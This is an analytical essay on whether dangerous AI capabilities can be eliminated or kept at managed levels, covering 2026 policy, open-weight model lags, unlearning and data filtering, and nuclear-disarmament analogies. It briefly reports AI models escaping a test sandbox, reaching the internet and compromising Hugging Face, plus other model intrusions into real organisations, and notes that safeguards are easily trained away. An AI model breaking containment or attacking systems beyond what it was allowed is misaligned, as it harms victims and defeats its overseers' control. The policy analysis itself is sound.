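# Eliminating dangerous AI capabilities or holding them at a managed level: which goal can be stable?

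## What would it mean to eliminate a dangerous AI capability, or to keep it at a managed level?

Governments that judge an AI capability too dangerous to leave alone can try to eliminate it or hold it at a managed level. *Elimination* means that no actor has the capability, either because those who had it gave it up or because nobody ever built it. A *managed residual level* means that named holders keep some of the capability, under agreed limits and supervision. Arms control has precedents for both. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a category of weapon, while treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union capped nuclear arsenals.

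Both goals apply to a *capability class*, meaning a kind of dangerous ability, regardless of which model has it. Examples include autonomous cyberattack, help with biological weapons and automated AI research. A rule against a single model would achieve little if a competitor's model could do the same thing.

Autonomous cyberattack, in which an AI system breaks into other people's computers without a person directing the steps, is a useful first case because it has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three intrusions into real organisations by its Claude models, and Meta disclosed one.

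If a group of states decided to eliminate this class, each would have to outlaw it at home and apply the law to its own military and intelligence services, which have the strongest reasons to want an exemption. Each company would have to test its models for the skill, remove it through training or delete the models, and keep later models from acquiring it. That is awkward because a model that can find a flaw to exploit can often find the same flaw to fix, and customers will pay for the fixes. Inspectors would have to establish that no machine in the country, declared or undeclared, holds a model with the skill.

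A managed level changes each of these jobs. The state would decide who may hold such models (perhaps a few developers and a cyber-defence agency), for what purposes and up to what strength. The company would guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, keep records of what the model does, and shut it down on order. Inspectors would start with a list of declared holders and compare it with what they find. They would still have to look for undeclared holders, and also judge whether a permitted system had exceeded its permitted strength, which is a question of degree.

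### Models, hardware and knowledge

A capability class depends on trained models, the hardware and activity that produce and run them, and the knowledge of how to do so. A government could try to eliminate any of these. If it eliminates only one, the others remain as *latent capability*, which someone could use to rebuild what it removed.

A company that deletes its AI models but keeps its data centres, training code and staff can train new ones, probably at lower cost than before, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Deletion also does not remove copies held elsewhere. Copies of an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters its developer has published, can remain on any number of private disks after the developer has destroyed the original.

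Hardware looks easier to control. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre contrasts software, which costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders, with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, which are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium. He therefore relies mainly on a *compute cap*, a limit on the computation used to train a model or on the chips an actor may hold. But a ban on large training runs leaves existing models in place, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it did, so Aguirre also proposes limiting how fast models run.

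Knowledge is the hardest of the three to remove. Nobody can take back a published paper or make an engineer forget a technique. States could restrict new research, but Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, doubts that a ban could last for decades, partly because limits on algorithmic research are hard to verify. Better algorithms also make hardware limits less effective, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation.

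Eliminating a capability that already exists means, in practice, removing the models and perhaps some of the hardware, while the means of recovering it remain. The prospects are better if nobody has built the capability yet. Aguirre would stop before it is built, because a finished system creates pressure to use it and can be stolen, and because its abilities are very hard to withdraw once they have spread.

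Because latent capability survives, both goals carry the risk of *breakout*, a secret or open dash from the permitted level to the forbidden capability. *Breakout time* is how long a capable actor would need to break out. The *response window* is the part of that time in which detection and a response can still prevent a decisive advantage. If other states discover a year-long breakout in the eleventh month, they have very little time to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as open questions how long an actor would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability, depending on where it starts.

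### What makes an arrangement stable

*Stability* here has three parts. Each party prefers to keep complying in ordinary times, the arrangement survives crises, and small violations do not slowly erode it.

In Carlsmith's simple model, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order is somewhere between one your country leads and one the rival leads.

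These numbers are illustrative. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, your own country's leadership a value of 1, and the shared order a value *s* between 0 and 1. When the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × *s*, so restraint is better whenever *s* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. When the rival rushes, holding back leaves you with a 40% chance of an order you like less, and rushing is better. So if *s* is above 5/9, there are two outcomes that neither side would leave on its own: mutual restraint and a mutual race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

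The result depends heavily on how risky governments believe rushing and waiting to be. A government that put the risk at 10% either way would compare 0.9 with 0.9 × *s*, and would rush for any *s* below 1. Carlsmith similarly argues that an actor who thinks the danger isn't real may press ahead regardless. The model also fits some capability classes much better than others. A country that built uncontrollable superintelligence would suffer the catastrophe too, whereas one that built a better cyberweapon would mostly harm others, unless it lost control of the weapon. An agreement on cyberattack would therefore probably have to rely more on detecting and stopping violations.

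Parties that comply in quiet years may act differently in a crisis, such as after an accusation, a theft of model weights or a military confrontation. Each must then judge whether the other is about to break out, and whether it would do better to move first. A short breakout time makes this worse because it leaves little time to find out whether an alarm is false.

Both bans and managed levels can erode without a crisis. Carlsmith expects a ban of several decades to weaken because many actors could develop AI unsafely and changes of political leadership will lead some parties to leave the agreement. He prefers arrangements that can also approve new systems once they meet a safety standard, partly because he thinks governments are more likely to adopt them. For managed levels, Aguirre concedes that as chips improve, a fixed cap on computation will apply to smaller and smaller clusters of machines,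 and that better algorithms may require a lower cap or make computation a poor measure of danger. Someone therefore has to keep revising the limit, and each revision gives those who hold the capability a chance to argue for a looser one.

Governments can hold an arrangement together through verification, enforcement and deterrence. *Verification* is how parties find out whether others comply, through declarations, inspections, technical monitoring or espionage. *Enforcement* is the response to a violation, from fines and prison terms to sanctions or force. Deterrence is meant to discourage parties from cheating in the first place. *Deterrence by denial* works by convincing a would-be cheat that the attempt would fail, as with Aguirre's metered chips, which would perform a set amount of work and then stop unless a regulator renewed permission. *Deterrence by punishment* relies on the threat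 of a penalty that would outweigh the gain. The two can overlap, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks AI dominance.

### The range of proposals

The main proposals for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, form a rough scale.

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put one into a bill in September 2026, the same month in which the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning.
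- **A halt until safety is shown.** Barnett and Scher want states to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development everywhere, and eventually to use it until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe.
- **A capped and supervised frontier.** Aguirre would start with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit in which developers count training computation) behind any model's output and an operating speed of at most 10^20 FLOP per second, with licences for powerful systems below those limits.
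- **Voluntary company controls.** Developers set their own safeguards and hire their own auditors, as six American companies undertook to do in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Barnett and Scher score several of these options by risk. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under the halt, and the risks of loss of control and misuse as high under a light-touch regime. These scores are the judgment of two analysts who favour a halt, and the halt's scores apply to one that states have already managed to put in place. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing the halt as a drawback.

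Many proposals combine the two goals. Aguirre explicitly separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they must manage, chiefly the powerful general-purpose systems that already exist. Prohibition requires clear definitions and practical verification, and it must be international because a developer can escape a local ban by moving. Management involves grey areas, so it depends on strong institutions. His test for the most dangerous systems is whether they combine high capability, high autonomy and great generality. Developers whose systems lack one of the three would face lighter liability.

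The Sanders-Casar bill also combines the two goals, eliminating some classes of capability and putting the rest under supervision. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of particular abilities, including unauthorised cyberattack, according to the sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

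The effect of such a bill depends on how it defines superintelligence. The announcement describes it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk cites a summary of the bill with a wider definition, which covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The last clause would extend the ban to some latent capabilities, and possibly to systems that companies already sell. In that case the law would require removal, although its sponsors speak of prevention.

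### Where policy stands in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An official American statement on "super intelligence" therefore concerns AI in general, not the hypothetical systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with Trump the same day. It describes four layers of control: technical safeguards inside the company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*,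 a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment applied that committee's test, which requires an agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He found nothing in the accord that legally compels the companies to change their behaviour or alters their commercial reasons to keep advancing.

The Accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One aim of the controls is to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which addresses accidents like the one at Hugging Face. But the Accord doesn't limit how good at intrusion a model may become, so even if every company complies,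 it falls short of a managed residual level in the sense used here.

The United States and China agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI, but they have not agreed to limit any capability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. It covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit what they may build. Bessent added that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy,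 The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

The prospects for binding American law improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, found no consensus among lawmakers as of 4 December on what a bill should contain. The leading ideas are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems, all of which would manage dangerous capabilities rather than eliminate them. Others are pressing for something stricter. Sanders called that week for AI development to be treated as a national emergency, and a new group called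 Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill already in Congress, may come back with audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By their count, the incoming Democratic majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has said that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

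## Which dangerous capabilities can still be eliminated?

Whether a dangerous capability can still be eliminated depends largely on how far it has spread, because deleting one copy of a model leaves the others in place. Superintelligence and fully automated AI research do not exist yet, so eliminating them means preventing anyone from building them. The strongest cyber capabilities exist only in restricted models, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers and decide who may use the models. Eliminating these capabilities means withdrawing or destroying the models. Other capabilities are already present in open-weight models and may be impossible to eliminate.

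A single class of capability can fall into all three groups, because weak versions spread while stronger ones stay restricted or unbuilt. This is true to some extent of cyberattack and help with biological weapons, so a government has to ask which levels of each it can still eliminate.

### Capabilities that nobody has built

In fully automated AI research, AI systems would do all the work of designing, training and testing their successors. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, then examined their claim that companies are close to full automation and found empirical support for it, but also a lot of uncertainty. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In a simple forecast by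 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, AI systems handle more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The work divides roughly into software engineering and "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. The evidence is better for engineering. On taste, IFP cites an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The comparison covers only one problem and two people, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It is also unclear whether partial automation has made AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarking shows a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

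If governments prevent a capability from being developed, they don't have to search for copies of it later. But it is hard to say where prevention should begin, because companies approach full automation by handing tasks to AI one at a time. A ban would have to specify which decisions a person must keep, and a company that stopped just short of that limit would already have most of what it needed to exceed it.

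IFP proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards deploying existing AI or making further automation safer. This is closer to holding capabilities at a managed level than to eliminating them. IFP stops short of recommending a ban because faster research might also bring economic growth and cures for disease. How much weight those benefits deserve depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, and the evidence IFP reviews doesn't settle that likelihood.

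### Capabilities confined to restricted models

Large AI developers publish *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A company's declaration that its model has reached one is useful evidence, but the company also sets the threshold and runs most of the tests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

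Developers began making similar statements about chemical and biological weapons a year earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes several. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Both companies were saying that they couldn't rule out the danger, not that they had demonstrated it.

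In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic is right, a model that can seriously help skilled attackers already exists behind restrictions, but capabilities at that higher threshold can still be prevented.

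There is independent evidence on cyberattack capabilities. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, against leading American models with their safeguards switched off. One test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, still above GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. The American models reached the most severe level, full control of the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

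A company can quickly withdraw a capability of this kind because it runs the model on its own machines. It can cut off customers, or make the public version refuse certain requests, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the company can still use the model, and so can any testers or agencies it gives access to. To eliminate the capability, the company would have to delete the weights, including backups and internal versions, or replace the model with one that lacks it.

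### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model limits a capability only until somebody publishes a model of similar strength. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The day's lag was the time since that date.

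The estimated lag of open-weight models depends on the statistical test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When it required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

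Both figures may be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and suggested that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Adjusting for that would raise Epoch's figure from four months to nearly eight.

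For cyber capabilities alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated corporate networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

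Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reported that Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. These studies use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again after July, but it is a reason to be careful about claiming that the gap is steadily narrowing.

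Open-weight models still may not keep up. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will match them. If Barry's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model is about as capable as closed models were in January or February, before the April jumps.

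If the recent pattern holds, a government that wanted to withdraw a new cyber capability worldwide would have perhaps half a year after the capability first appeared in a closed model. After that, it would probably face published copies. Few international agreements are negotiated that quickly, so a plan to eliminate restricted capabilities needs rules on publication from the start.

### Capabilities that anyone can download

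AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, block users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training. In AISI's tests, safeguards were barely an obstacle. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

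Open-weight models already have real offensive cyber ability. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

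A result from October is harder to discount because it involved software that millions of people use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on six recent Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing to develop. A few months earlier, a Semafor column, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, had judged that Chinese open-weight models did not yet seem able to do much damage. The Firefox result weakens that judgment but not the column's main argument, which is that nobody could enforce a ban on such models, so governments should prepare for a world that has them.

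States could still make these models less convenient to use by ordering hosting sites to remove them, punishing companies that offer them as a service, and restricting the hardware that runs them at scale. These measures would deter casual users and respectable businesses more than criminals or foreign intelligence services. A cap on training computation wouldn't cover these models unless it were far below the levels now under discussion. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The ceiling of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposes is more than 170 times higher.

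It may be more useful to reduce what the capability can achieve. The Firefox attacks depend on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which Mozilla could shorten. Such defences can make a given level of capability less dangerous over time, though they don't eliminate it.

Nobody seems to have measured AI's ability to help with biological weapons as carefully. Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic introduced its stricter protections in May 2025, scores 143.4 on Epoch's general index. By the end of that year, several open-weight models had higher scores, although the margins of error overlap. If ability in biology rises with general ability, a level of ability that Anthropic thought too risky to release without extra protection has been available for download for about a year. That assumption is quite uncertain, because a general index doesn't measure biological assistance, and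 AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

### Taking a capability out of a model

Developers can try to eliminate one ability without deleting the whole model. They can use *unlearning*, training a finished model further so that it loses the ability, or *data filtering*, removing the relevant material before training so that the model never acquires the ability.

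Unlearning is attractive because it works on existing models. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous topics no longer produce the internal activity needed to answer, while leaving its activity on other topics alone. But the dangerous knowledge often seems to remain in the model. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. According to O'Brien and colleagues, most safeguards that developers add after training fail within a few hundred steps of further training by someone trying to undo them, and many fail within a few dozen.

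Their own study tests filtering instead. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same amount of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded every document that contained two or more such terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version, used for the final phase of training, passed those documents to a second program and kept the ones it classified as harmless. The second program added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

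The researchers tested the models on biology exam questions that experts consider a reasonable stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon with the models' help. They had to correct the exam first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they couldn't compare the possible answers, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

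The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, and the models still had much less of the knowledge than the unfiltered one. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this training as the unlearning methods they compared. Ordinary further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it soon made circuit breaking ineffective.

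Filtering has a serious gap, however, because a model can still use a fact it never learned if a person or a search tool supplies a document containing it. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. They also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores.

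The study is encouraging about preventing a model from learning specialised knowledge, but less so about eliminating a capability. Its models are small by current standards, and a frontier model might work out some of the knowledge filtered from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues mention a related experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), but it used models with at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of further training. Filtering also doesn't affect models already in circulation. Relying on it would require every developer to filter every future model, and one unfiltered open-weight release would undo much of the benefit.

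Filtering may be better suited to holding a capability at a managed level than to eliminating it. The researchers point out that a company could keep the sensitive documents in a separate database and let its model consult them only when working for trusted users. A stolen copy of the model would then be less dangerous, and the company could withdraw access to the documents much more easily than it could remove knowledge from the weights.

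### What removal costs

Most of these abilities have legitimate uses, and how much would be lost by removing them differs greatly between classes. The loss is probably smallest in biology. The most sensitive material is a small and fairly distinct part of the training data, and the filtered models lost nothing measurable outside biology. Some researchers would still lose useful help. For example, the exam used in *Deep Ignorance* includes questions about viruses that carry genes into cells, which matter for gene therapy as well as for weapons. Restrictions can also be too broad. Semafor reported that Anthropic's Fable model passes even simple biology questions to a weaker model.

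Cyberattack skills are harder to separate from useful ones. To turn a security fix into an attack, a model has to read code, understand what the fix changed and work out what was wrong before, which a good maintenance programmer also does. Filtering out enough training text to prevent this might make the model bad at programming. Defenders would also lose tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway models in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

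Automated AI research would be the most costly capability to eliminate, because it draws on software engineering and scientific judgment, which are among the most valuable things AI companies sell. There is also no small body of dangerous facts that developers could remove instead. A government that wanted to prevent full automation would have to leave the underlying skill in place and regulate what developers do with capable models, for example by limiting how much computing power their research agents can use or requiring people to approve major experiments.

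### Deleting the strongest closed models

If every company deleted all its models stronger than the best open-weight one, that open-weight model would be the best AI in the world. If this had happened in July 2026, the top score on the Chrome test would have fallen from 76.2% to 32.2%, and no remaining model in the comparison could have taken full control of the target. Average progress through the simulated network attack would have fallen from 28.5 of its 32 steps to 17. On Epoch's general index, the average gap between the best model and the best open-weight model in early 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

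Those are real reductions, but deleting more closed models could not reduce anyone's capabilities below what published models provide, and each stronger open-weight release would raise that level. An agreement that destroyed closed models but still allowed developers to publish model weights would lose its effect within months. Current American policy doesn't address this problem. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leave out open-source models, according to The Next Web.

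The four-to-seven-month lag measures how quickly open-weight developers have followed closed models while those models were available to learn from. It doesn't measure how long it would take to rebuild what the companies had deleted. One way to learn from closed models is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House claims that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, though some experts are sceptical, according to Semafor. If distillation matters as much as the White House believes, open-weight developers would progress more slowly once the stronger models were gone.

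The companies that had deleted their models might recover faster, because they would keep their latent capability and could skip many of the failed experiments that preceded the original model. Any estimate of how long that would take is a guess. But without a lasting ban on retraining, deletion would only delay the capability's return, and the ban would have to cover hardware and research.

Deletion would also make any surviving copy more valuable. If everyone else had complied in July, a state that secretly kept one leading American model would have had the only AI system that could take full control through those Chrome flaws. This advantage is smaller when the gap between closed and open-weight models is small, but deleting the closed models then also achieves less.

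## Why do some strategists think zero nuclear weapons would be less stable than a few?

A hidden copy of a dangerous AI model gives its holder a bigger advantage once everyone else has deleted theirs, just as a hidden nuclear weapon does once other countries have disarmed. Nuclear strategists have argued about this problem for decades. It returned to public debate in 2007, when four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, called for a world without nuclear weapons. President Obama adopted the goal in 2009.

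Thomas Schelling, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he objected that hardly anyone had asked why such a world should be safer than one with some nuclear weapons. He thought drastic cuts made sense but had doubts about going to zero.

### The race to rebuild

Schelling argued that a country that had scrapped its warheads would still have the knowledge, people and laboratories to make new ones. He therefore described "having the bomb" as a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling guessed that India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

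Governments would also prepare to use this latent capability. Schelling wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. He thought that only fear of a whistle-blower gave reason to doubt such a hiding place. He expected any responsible government to make sure it could get bomb material in a crisis, and to assume that other governments had done the same.

Schelling concluded that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". If a major war broke out or looked imminent, each government would expect its rivals to start rebuilding their weapons and would fear finishing second. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories and stores while it went on building. It could also threaten to do so unless the enemy admitted inspectors, or attack the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Former nuclear powers would foresee this, so they would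 keep rebuilding teams on alert and choose targets in advance.

It might take little suspicion to start the race. Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to a crisis in which nobody rearms, 0.8 to one in which it alone rearms, 0.5 to one in which both sides rearm, and 0 to one in which only the rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival is rearming, restraint has an expected value of 1 − *p* and rearming has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.3*p*. Rearming is better once *p* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. These values are made up, but they illustrate how a government that would much prefer mutual restraint can still decide to race.

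In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) argues that history gives less reason to fear such races than Schelling's generation believed. He says early nuclear strategists misread July 1914 as a case in which mobilisation timetables caused a war that nobody wanted. Most historians now think the war resulted from deliberate political decisions. Gavin also finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races have been the main causes of modern wars.

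This counts against the idea that every crisis would turn nuclear. It is weaker evidence against Schelling's main scenario, in which countries go to war for political reasons and then race to rebuild nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended.

The record since 1945 is more encouraging. Schelling counted about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons but didn't use them. He thought a powerful taboo was part of the reason. The United States even lost in Vietnam without using them. If the taboo survived abolition, it might also restrain the first country to rearm, although a government that feared for its survival might be less restrained than the United States was in Vietnam.

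### Why states might cheat from the start

In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a country with sensible leaders would cheat on a ban even before any crisis. Warheads are small and light enough to move in a van or a small boat, so he thought no inspectorate could police a ban on them. Since some countries might cheat, all would have a strong incentive to do so, including those that would rather comply. If one of them later feared for its existence, Waltz expected a "mad scramble to rearm".

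Waltz also thought abolition would remove a valuable safeguard, because he credited nuclear weapons with the long peace among the major powers. He claimed that states armed with them had never fought one another, though he acknowledged continued bloodshed between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, reply that nobody can prove that deterrence explains why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some analysts attribute this to luck and point to accidents and misunderstandings that could have led to nuclear war.

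### What ten hidden warheads could do

How much a country gains by cheating depends on what its rivals still have. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn argued that parties to an agreement can tolerate a violation only if its military effect is small in percentage terms, as Ford (2010) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. Ten hidden warheads equal less than 1% of a rival's 1,500 and 10% of a rival's 100, but if the rival has none, they give the cheater a monopoly.

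These percentages don't account for how many of the rival's weapons would survive an attack. Suppose two countries may each keep the same number of single-warhead missiles in separate silos, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it hits. If one country fires all its permitted missiles, one at each silo, an average of 30% of the other's missiles survive. If it has also hidden ten warheads, it can hit ten silos a second time.

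| Permitted warheads on each side | Rival's average survivors if the attacker has no hidden warheads | Rival's average survivors if the attacker has hidden ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, and the attacker has a monopoly |
| 10 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 30 | 27.9 |
| 1,500 | 450 | 447.9 |

At each level above zero, the hidden warheads destroy about two more missiles. A rival with 30 missiles could retaliate almost as well after losing two, but a rival with three might no longer be able to retaliate.

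Whether 28 surviving missiles are enough depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The planners who worked out its limits assumed that a country must be able to hit 150 to 300 urban targets after absorbing a first strike. Blair, Esin and colleagues (2010) consider this standard out of date and argue in *Smaller and Safer* that the certain loss of ten cities would deter. In the example above, only the 1,500-warhead level meets the planners' standard. The 100-warhead level meets the ten-city standard even after cheating, but the ten-warhead level falls short even if everyone complies. So "a few" has to mean enough weapons for several to survive a first strike, which could be far more than ten.

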